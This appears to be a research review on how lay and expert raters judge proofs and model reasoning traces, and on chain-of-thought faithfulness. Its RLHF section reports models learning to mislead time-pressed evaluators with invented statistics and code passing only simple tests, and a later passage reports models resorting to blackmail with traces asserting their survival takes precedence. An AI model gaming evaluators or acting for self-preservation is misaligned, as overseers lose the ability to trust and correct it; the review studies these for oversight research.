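In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians. A camera in the screen tracked their eye movements. Participants read alone for as long as they liked, then marked each argument valid or invalid.

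| Argument | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 3, many errors | 9 | 0 |
| Multiples of 3, sound proof | 11 | 7 |
| Multiples of 3, missing reason | 4 | 5 |
| Multiples of 3, converse | 11 | 0 |
| Integral of 1/x | 11 | 6 |
| Infinitely many primes of a certain kind | 8 | 0 |

Three of the arguments had clear mistakes: the one with many errors, the one that proved the converse, and the one about primes. The mathematicians rejected these arguments 36 times out of 36, and the undergraduates 26 times out of 54 (48%).

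The argument about primes is a good example of an error that readers can miss because the text reads smoothly. The argument is meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5 and 13 do. It starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes. Multiplying them together and adding 4 gives a new number that also leaves remainder 1. The next step is the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 is divisible by a prime that leaves remainder 1. The rest follows correctly from this claim, but the claim is false, since 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. A reader can find the error with simple arithmetic, but only after stopping to ask why the claim should be true.

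Researchers use the term "warrant" for the reason that connects one line of an argument to the next. Written proofs leave out many warrants because the writer expects readers to supply them. A reader therefore has to notice that a step needs a reason, work out what the reason is, and decide whether it is good enough. Someone who checks only the words and symbols on the page can miss a false step because the faulty reason isn't written down.

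The eye movements suggest that mathematicians did more of this work. They moved between lines about 79 times per argument, compared with 53 times for undergraduates, and most of the extra movements were back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the primes argument, the two groups differed most at steps that needed a warrant, though this result is less secure (p = 0.046). The tracker also records only where people looked, not what they were thinking.

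The undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about six minutes in total on formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contained most of the logic. Total reading times did not differ significantly between the groups, so the students were not simply rushing.

Inglis and Alcock found no sign that either group began by skimming an argument to grasp its overall structure. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually skimmed first, but her eye movements showed otherwise. Experts, like the students in the earlier study, can be wrong about how they read.

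The undergraduates rejected the argument with the missing reason more often than the mathematicians did (14 of the 18, compared with 7 of the 12). The difference could be due to chance, but some mathematicians may have known why the step was true and filled the gap without objecting.

Neither experiment used lay raters in the strict sense. The students had chosen to study mathematics and had taken university courses in it. People without that training would probably find these arguments harder, particularly where they had to read the notation first. Both studies also used arguments of only a few lines, and longer arguments would have more places where a fault could go unnoticed.

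### Time and a search engine

GPQA, a test published by Rein, Hou and colleagues in 2023, gives some idea of how much lay raters might gain from looking things up. Specialists wrote its multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be hard for outsiders even with a search engine. Other specialists, who had or were studying for doctorates in the same field, answered 65% correctly. The non-experts had similar training in other fields. They could search the web freely but could not ask a language model, and they spent more than half an hour on a typical question. They answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

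These people answered questions rather than judging someone else's argument, and a written argument might have given them something to check. Their results still show that general ability, time and web access are poor substitutes for training in a field. A physicist judging a reasoning trace about organic chemistry may do little better than any other outsider.

GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared. By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90% on its most selective set of 198 questions, leaving little room to separate the best models. Non-experts who judge a current model's answers to such questions are far less likely than the model to know the answer.

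### How good are the experts?

Researchers usually test lay raters against expert verdicts, so errors by the experts affect the results. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, often with an official solution beside it, and could skip proofs that were beyond them.

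Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. The researchers present this figure as human accuracy, but it measures agreement. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives an error rate of about 5% per judge, or an accuracy of about 95%.

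The true error rate could be higher if the judges tended to miss the same faults, which is plausible because some errors are hard for anyone to see. For much of the project, the judges also saw a list of possible problems written by the model o4-mini, which could have led two judges to the same mistake. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts no more often after the lists were introduced, which is somewhat reassuring. They also found that most disagreements came from one judge overlooking an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented.

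GPT-5, a model from August 2025, matched the human verdicts on 89.3% of a test set in a single attempt. The judges' 90.4% is a reasonable comparison, since both figures measure agreement with a fallible human verdict. The similar scores suggest that the model was already about as reliable as one of these specialists at judging competition proofs. Only 36% of the proofs in the test set were correct, so a judge who rejected every proof would have scored 64%.

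The judges also caught errors that checking the final answer would have missed. On one set of problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% when the proof had to be correct as well as the answer, and o3's fell by almost 30%. Raters also could not rely on the models to report their own failures, since only 114 of more than 1,700 faulty solutions included a statement that the model had been unable to solve the problem.

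### When experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree about an argument even when none of them has overlooked anything. In Inglis and Alcock's study, the mathematicians split six to six over the argument about the integral of 1/x. One thought it was probably valid but relied on hidden assumptions. Another objected that it was unclear which definitions of the logarithm and exponential functions the argument used, and therefore what it could assume. Five of the 12 also rejected the sound proof about multiples of 3, at least one because its steps were badly ordered and poorly explained.

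Twelve people are too few to show how common such splits are, but *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) found substantial disagreement among 109 research mathematicians over a single argument from undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. People who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. A study that relied on one mathematician for its expert verdict could therefore have got a different verdict from a mathematician in another field.

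In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid, but disagreed about two arguments they regarded as unusual, one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. Together with the unanimous rejection of the three clearly faulty arguments, this suggests that expert verdicts are most dependable when there is a definite error to find, and less dependable when the question is how much an author may leave out.

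In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, researchers told nine mathematicians that arguments came from either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates. The mathematicians' evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. Experts may likewise judge a proof differently if they know a language model wrote it, which is a reason to hide its origin from experts as well as lay raters.

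Expert mistakes could also affect studies in which raters only compare answers with a key. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with answers the researchers could check. GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints but able to search the literature and run calculations, got 49 of the final answers right. When a model is this accurate, a mismatch between its answer and the key could come from a mistake in the key. Even careful lay raters who mark answers against a key, as the undergraduates in the study by Hua and colleagues did, would reject a correct answer if the key was wrong.

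## What sways raters who cannot check the reasoning?

Raters who can't check the steps of an argument still have to score it. They can see whether the conclusion sounds right, whether the text looks technical, how long it is, and whether it comes with an explanation. If these features affect the score, the score partly measures them, even if it is labeled as a score for reasoning.

Researchers can detect this by changing only the feature and keeping the reasoning the same. Suppose they added a few lines of true but irrelevant algebra to the faulty proof about odd numbers. The proof would be as wrong as before, so any rise in its correctness scores would have to come from how the extra lines look. Psychologists ran experiments like this long before language models existed.

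### Believable conclusions

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) tested whether people judge an argument by its logic or by whether they already believe its conclusion. The study used syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. For example, if no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, then some addictive things are not cigarettes. This argument is valid, and most people believe its conclusion.

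Swapping two terms in the premises makes the argument invalid, though its conclusion is still true: no addictive things are cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. If some cigarettes were cheap but expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false.

The participants were students at Plymouth Polytechnic. In most versions, they read a short passage containing the premises. The researchers told them to assume that everything in it was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion had to follow. The table gives the percentage of arguments they accepted.

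| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the argument was valid. In the second, a group who saw only the premises, without the passage, showed the same bias. For the third, the researchers stressed logical necessity more in the instructions and repeated the key sentence at the end, but students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

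Logic affected students' judgments more when they did not believe the conclusion. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations for this in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so they accept one that the premises merely allow. Better instructions might correct this misunderstanding but would help less with raters who never check the logic.

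The students' explanations fit the idea that many had not checked the reasoning. In the first experiment, 22 of the 24 students accepted the invalid argument with a believable conclusion. When they explained why, only six of the 22 mentioned both premises, and 14 brought in irrelevant information. But people may invent such reasons after deciding.

These students could have checked the arguments, since the premises were in front of them in plain English. Belief bias therefore doesn't depend on a lack of specialist knowledge. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) later also found belief bias in 157 participants, who were slower and less accurate when a conclusion's validity conflicted with its believability.

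The odd-numbers proof is an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, the combination that most often led students to accept a bad argument. Raters who see the right answer beside a reasoning trace face the same combination whenever the model reaches that answer through faulty steps.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless mathematics

In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues added useless brain science to explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging others' knowledge than their own, which only restates the finding. Some participants saw these explanations with an added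 statement that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits, which gives a location but no reason for the mistake.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results from 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience to the bad explanations raised novices' and students' ratings of them, but not experts' ratings. Experts found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it. Taking the course apparently did not protect students from being swayed by the neuroscience, though 22 people are too few to settle that.

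Later work supports a small effect of irrelevant neuroscience on laypeople's ratings. Väth and colleagues cite Bennett and McLaughlin's analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but statistically clear effect. In their own online study, Väth and colleagues asked 430 people, from school leavers to neuroscience professors, to rate explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. The gap between ratings of good and bad explanations was also surprisingly small at every level of expertise, so raters had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones as well as ignoring the irrelevant neuroscience.

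The same researchers got a different result in the classroom. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Good explanations averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while bad ones averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. These students had some scientific training, and the exercise took place in a lecture on good scientific practice, which may have made them more critical. The results also varied considerably from year to year and came from a single example.

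Mathematics can have a similar effect on people who don't use it in their work. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 people online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random, with an equation that supposedly described "sequential effects", which were irrelevant to both papers. Participants rated the quality of each paper's research from 0 to 100.

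| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The equation raised ratings only among people outside mathematics, science, technology and medicine, although the medical group was too small to show much. People who had read more than 100 research reports were still affected. This is a problem for studies that select raters for general education, since these participants were well educated and used to reading research. As Eriksson points out, the experiment can't show that mathematical training made the difference, because people who choose different degrees also differ in other ways.

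Explanations may sway raters even without technical vocabulary. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) compared explanations containing neuroscience jargon with ones that simply mentioned the brain. The 159 participants responded to both in much the same way.

### Length

An explanation with an extra sentence about the brain is also longer, so the 2008 participants might have given higher ratings because of length. To separate the two effects, Weisberg and colleagues wrote long and short versions of each explanation, with and without neuroscience. To lengthen the versions without neuroscience, they added psychological wording that explained nothing. More than 300 undergraduates and online workers rated the explanations from −3 to 3.

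| Comparison | Higher average | Lower average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad explanation | 0.58 (good) | −0.13 (bad) | 0.71 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 (with) | 0.11 (without) | 0.23 |
| Long or short | 0.34 (long) | 0.12 (short) | 0.22 |

Padding and neuroscience each raised ratings by about a third as much as a real explanation did. Their effects add up to about 0.45, nearly two-thirds of the difference between a good explanation and a bad one. A bad explanation with both would therefore still tend to score slightly below a plain, short, good one. That gap could easily vanish or reverse in a study with a handful of raters and a few dozen items.

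*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that people like for poor reasons. For instance, people prefer explanations with more causes and ones that give the phenomenon an empty label. A reasoning trace can easily have both features, by listing several considerations where one would do and by naming "a symmetry argument" without giving one.

These experiments used explanations only a few sentences long, but a model's reasoning trace can be many pages long. The benefit of length probably has a limit. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, people found full traces helpful less often than short explanations that argued for the answer.

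### Explanations with no relevant content

Researchers can test explanations by giving some people an explanation with no useful content. Medical researchers use placebos, treatments with no active ingredient, in the same way, to find out how much of a drug's effect comes from being treated at all.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used prose explanations that language models had written for forecasts of a household's weekly electricity consumption. A small statistical program made the forecasts. Judges estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. All of them saw the data behind the forecast and figures showing how much each input had contributed. Some also read the explanation of that forecast, while others read one written for a different week.

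| Explanation | Correct judgements | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this week's forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For another week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The judges in this experiment were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. The researchers used them as stand-ins for non-expert readers and acknowledge that the results are not direct evidence about human psychology.

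Neither the real nor the mismatched explanations made the judges detectably more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the rise in confidence came from the presence of text, not its content. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The rise was about a tenth of a point, and for the mismatched explanations it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). The real explanations raised confidence slightly more. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show that the two kinds have equal effects.

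In a second, more worrying result from the same paper, the researchers made the program's forecasts unreliable by feeding it false data, with consumption far too low for winter weeks or far too high for summer ones. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they had no explanation, and 15% when they had one. The explanations accurately described how the program had used the false data, which made the forecasts sound sensible. An explanation can therefore accurately describe how a program reached its output and still make judges worse at noticing that the output is unreliable.

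Whether people would react the same way is an open question. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would do worse. They cite two 2025 papers by Shymanski, Brue and Sen, who found that users were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with ones they could act on. However, a person might be satisfied with a placebo explanation without believing that the answer is correct.

### Training a model on approval

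In the experiments above, researchers put the misleading feature into the text, but training can also put it there. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to approve wrong answers that are well argued, the training will favour such answers.

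Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that are now long out of date. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. The evaluators therefore only had time to search for relevant lines.

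In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it and write their own tests. Neither group consisted of lay raters, since the evaluators had the skills for their task and were limited mainly by time.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. The table shows evaluators' mistakes before and after each kind of training.

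| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All judgements mistaken, before | All judgements mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the model was trained, evaluators approved between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points more answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first reading condition, evaluators were then wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They had not become lazier, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

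Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, for instance by defending one option and then concluding in favor of the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with an argument about academic publishing because of its made-up statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them.

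### The dispute over the training set-up

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of standard training that was not designed to make the model mislead anyone. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they set out to build on the work, they inspected its code and found that the model had rarely seen enough of a passage to answer the question.

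During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to identify the right answer, and it judged that about 88% did not. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. Training on those rewards could therefore make the model more persuasive, with little chance of making it more correct.

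The critics then reran the reading task with general chatbot preferences as the reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

This rerun doesn't fully settle what caused the original result. When the critics removed the full passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. That fall had been the sign that the original model was exploiting the reward model. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore also have mattered, although the critics' summary attributes the original result entirely to the missing text. The critics tested only one of the three conditions and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows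 how often their corrected model's wrong answers would fool people.

The programming condition had milder faults. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics think these faults probably don't explain most of the effect.

In a reply published with the critique, the original authors say they left the passages out deliberately, to imitate real raters, who have no time to check long documents. They also note that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that they themselves never rewarded deception directly. But their paper doesn't mention either choice, and readers would not expect them from its description of "standard, innocuous practices".

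Whichever side is right about the training, the evaluators' mistakes show that capable people who are short of time approve many more wrong answers when those answers are well argued. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that the danger exists and say it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

The disputed set-up also fairly represents what could happen if developers trained a model on lay raters' scores for the correctness of difficult proofs. Like a reward model that isn't given the passage, a rater who doesn't understand the steps can judge only how an argument sounds.

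### When a cue is informative

Relying on visible features can sometimes be reasonable. Careful authors tend to write clearly, and an argument that contradicts itself is usually wrong somewhere. A feature helps raters if, among the texts they are judging, it is more common in sound reasoning than in unsound.

Raters' scores depend heavily on which arguments they are given. In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, students judging syllogisms were right 92% of the time when belief and logic pointed to the same answer, and 27% of the time when they conflicted. At those rates, they would score about 86% on a test where one argument in ten involved a conflict and about 60% where half did, so neither score would measure their general ability to judge arguments. A panel that catches most errors from a model whose faulty reasoning usually leads to absurd conclusions may miss many from a better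 model whose faulty reasoning usually leads to true ones.

A feature that sways raters also distorts a comparison less if both texts have it. In another part of their 2015 study, Weisberg and colleagues asked 255 people to choose between a good and a bad explanation. People generally chose the good one when both explanations contained neuroscience or neither did. They had trouble only when the bad explanation had neuroscience and the good one did not. Comparing two models that write at similar length and in a similar style is therefore safer than comparing a terse model with a wordy one.

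Training can remove a useful warning sign. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, spotting contradictions helped evaluators reject wrong answers before the model was trained. After training, the model stopped contradicting itself, so consistency was no longer much evidence that an answer was right, but evaluators still trusted it.

Developers may be able to make other features more informative. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurate models are with how accurate people believe them to be. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, according to a summary from UC Irvine (2025). Steyvers says there that models can learn to write explanations that help people gauge uncertainty and tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater who can't check a proof could then use a phrase such as "I am not sure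 of this step", provided the model writes it mainly where the step is likely to be wrong.

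## Can readers tell from the text how the model reached its answer?

Even if a rater finds every step of a trace sound, the model may not have used those steps to reach its answer. Process faithfulness depends on whether it did, and training in the subject may not help a reader judge that.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, illustrate the problem using the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Suppose a program writes the sequence one number at a time, rereading its list before writing the next. It could get 42 by adding products of earlier numbers: 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. It could also multiply 14 by 18/6, because a simple formula gives the ratio of each Catalan number to the one before. Both methods produce the same list, so a mathematician can confirm that every number is right but can't tell from the list which method the program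 used.

Language models also build on their own output. They write a trace one token at a time, and only the text so far carries information from one round of computation to the next. The text must therefore contain the results that later rounds need, but it doesn't have to show how the model got them.

A trace can even have almost no influence on the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 100 anecdotes and asked whether the author of each was in the wrong. When the prompt included a cue favouring one answer, the model's agreement with that answer rose from 37% to 95%. The researchers also restarted the model many times from each point in its traces to measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. Without the cue, 58% of traces had at least one step that clearly changed that chance by more than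 ten percentage points. With the cue, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but only 15% of traces had such a step.

A motive stated in a trace is not always the real one. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied traces from a fictional scenario in which models resorted to blackmail. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing such sentences hardly changed what the models did, although a reader would naturally take them as the reason for the blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

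### Eighty people and 50 questions

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could tell which earlier sentence in a trace a later one depended on. Of their 80 participants, 47 had a bachelor's degree and 28 a master's. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B working on grade-school arithmetic problems, so the mathematics would not be an obstacle.

The researchers defined dependence by deletion. Let s₁, s₂, and so on be the sentences of a trace, and let M(…) be the sentence a model writes after a given text. For a target sentence sₜ and an earlier sentence sᵢ, they compared:

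- sₜ = M(problem, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)
- sₜ′ = M(problem, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without sᵢ)

The target depends on sᵢ if sₜ′ differs significantly in meaning from sₜ. An AI judge rated the similarity of the two versions from 1 to 10. The model always chose its most likely next token, so random variation could not explain a change.

Each of the 50 questions offered four earlier sentences, and the target depended on only one of them. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion.

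In one problem, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The target sentence was "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." Participants chose from these sentences:

- A: "And Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle."
- B: "First, let me note down the information given."
- C: "Seattle has 20 sheep."
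- D: "That's straightforward."

Most participants chose A, but the correct answer was C. When the researchers deleted C, the model began its next sentence with "So if I can figure out how many sheep Charleston has".

Participants got 29.0% of the questions right on average, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48%. Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28%, and the others 30%. People who had come across reasoning traces before did no better than those who hadn't, and spending longer on a question didn't help. Answers chosen by at least half the participants were right only 40% of the time.

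Accuracy was 37.8% for traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for those by Qwen3-32B. The Qwen figure is below chance, which suggests that participants shared an idea of how the sentences were connected and that it led them to the wrong answers. The tests of the difference between models allowed for variation between participants but not between questions. With only about 25 questions per model, a different selection might have given quite different figures.

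### What the deletion test measures

The sheep question shows that the test's result can differ from an ordinary reading of the reasoning. People who chose A were right that the target depends on Charleston having four times as many sheep as Seattle, but deleting A made no significant difference because the trace repeats that fact just before the target.

The trace also gives Seattle's 20 sheep more than once, and the number is in the problem too. Deleting C therefore removed no information, though it changed what the model wrote next. Either continuation could have led to the correct total of 260.

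In another question, DeepSeek-R1 works out that 16 discounted glasses cost $64, then writes, "Wait, is that right?" According to the deletion test, this sentence depended on the opening words of the trace, "Okay, let's see." When those words were deleted, the model went straight on to state the total cost. Most participants instead chose the step that calculates the discounted price of a glass. Their failure to predict the effect of deleting a few filler words is little evidence that they misunderstood the reasoning.

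One possible explanation is that the model was almost equally likely to check its work or to finish, so a trivial change in wording could change which it did. Because the researchers generated only the most likely continuation, their test can't distinguish a small change in the model's probabilities from a large one. If the chance of "Wait" as the next word fell from 51% to 49%, the model could write something completely different, but if it fell from 95% to 55%, that word would stay the same.

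Macar and colleagues avoid this problem by generating many continuations and comparing how often each outcome occurs. They also found that an idea often reappears after a researcher removes it, so they kept resampling until it stayed out of the trace. Replacement sentences that the model had written itself in that context had larger and more reliable effects than sentences inserted from elsewhere. Deleting a sentence may likewise leave a text that the model would have been unlikely to write.

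The AI judge is another possible source of error. It compared each original sentence with a new version that broke off partway through. If it misjudged whether the meaning had changed, the answer key would have contained errors, and participants who understood the trace would have lost marks.

The study by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg is good evidence that people can't easily predict which sentences affect a model's next sentence. It is weaker evidence on whether they can tell how the model reached its final answer, because the questions were about intermediate sentences.

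### Would better readers do better?

The participants were not specialists in language models, so their results can't show that expertise never helps. Someone who knew how often models repeat themselves might have ruled out A in the sheep question. Experiments with AI readers suggest that training helps only partly.

The wording of a sentence may tell readers little about how much it affected the answer. In a geometry trace described by Du and colleagues, one sentence suggests a possible error in the problem setup, and a later one suggests that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The earlier sentence had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the later one raised it from about 52% to 94%, even though the two look equally important.

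The researchers then trained models to find such influential steps from the text, using traces in which they had already measured each step's effect. Of the steps the models ranked in the top 0.5%, 55% to 60% were influential in traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% were in traces that ended in a right answer. Both results were better than chance, since about 2% of all steps were influential. Random error in the measurements doesn't fully explain the low score on right answers, because it would still have allowed a score of about 72%. The models may have done better on wrong answers partly because the influential step was often the one that stated the answer, which is easy to spot.

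Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, compared reading the text with examining the model's internal activity as ways to identify steps that could be removed without preventing the model from reaching the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model that could follow the mathematics, classified at most 60% of steps correctly from the text. Small classifiers trained on the internal activity of the model that wrote the steps reached at least 80%. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because the researchers used internal signals to label the steps and trained the classifiers on those labels. Even so, Gemini's result suggests that being good at mathematics is not enough to tell from the text which steps the model needed.

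Mathematical training may even lead readers to focus on the wrong sentences. A person checking whether a proof is correct has good reason to concentrate on the calculations. But in the models studied in *Thought Anchors* (2025), sentences containing plans or expressions of uncertainty had more influence than those containing calculations or recalled facts.

### The traces people find easiest to understand

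If people's ratings reflected how models work, the traces they found most understandable might also be the most useful for training other models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* with questions about overlapping periods in people's lives, such as which position a politician held while serving in the European Parliament.

The study used four kinds of trace. DeepSeek R1 wrote long traces, which GPT-4o-mini turned into summaries and explanations. A program produced the fourth kind by filling in a short template with the relevant fact (for instance, that the politician was general secretary of a party from 2018 to 2022) and the relation between the dates.

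The researchers recruited 100 people online, split them into groups of 25, and showed each group one kind of trace. Each person rated five examples on a scale of 1 to 5, then rated how demanding the task was. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* reports the same ratings.

| Trace | "I could follow each step" | "Helped me understand why the model concluded" as it did | Mental demand |
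|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.46 | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Template | 4.84 | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but they are probably averages, since the median of 125 whole-number ratings can't be 4.84.

Before collecting the ratings, the researchers trained four small models on each kind of trace. Three of the four answered most accurately after training on R1's traces, the kind that people rated lowest. Training on the template traces, which people rated highest, generally gave the worst results.

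The study doesn't show which traces best reflect a model's process. A text can be useful for training without describing how its author worked, and the R1 traces were much longer than the template ones, which could account for much of the difference in ratings. But the template scored 4.86 for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, even though its format came from the researchers' rules rather than any model's own way of working.

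A further experiment showed that a model's stated reasons and its answers can be only loosely connected. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on right answers paired with deliberately wrong traces. It then answered 63.9% of new questions correctly but identified the relation between the dates correctly in only 20.4% of its traces. After training on correct traces, it identified the relation more often (47.1%) but answered fewer questions correctly (52.9%). Wrong traces did not always help, and a larger model did slightly worse with them. The researchers also overstate their findings when they conclude that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent, because their test only failed to find a significant connection.

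### What a high score says about the process

A high score for "good reasoning" shows that raters found the text convincing or easy to follow. If the raters could check the steps, the score may also be evidence that the argument is sound. It is little evidence that the model used those steps to reach its answer, no matter how many raters agree.

Low scores can be somewhat more informative. If the reasoning in a trace favors one option and the model then chooses another without explanation, a reader can reasonably doubt that the trace determined the answer. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful when it omits a hint that influenced the answer, because any readable explanation has to leave out a lot.

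Using readers' verdicts as the standard for process faithfulness can also penalise tests that intervene on the model for being right. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares automatic measures, including one based on removing steps, with the human labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*. If a measure detected an influence that the labellers couldn't see, that detection would be counted as an error.

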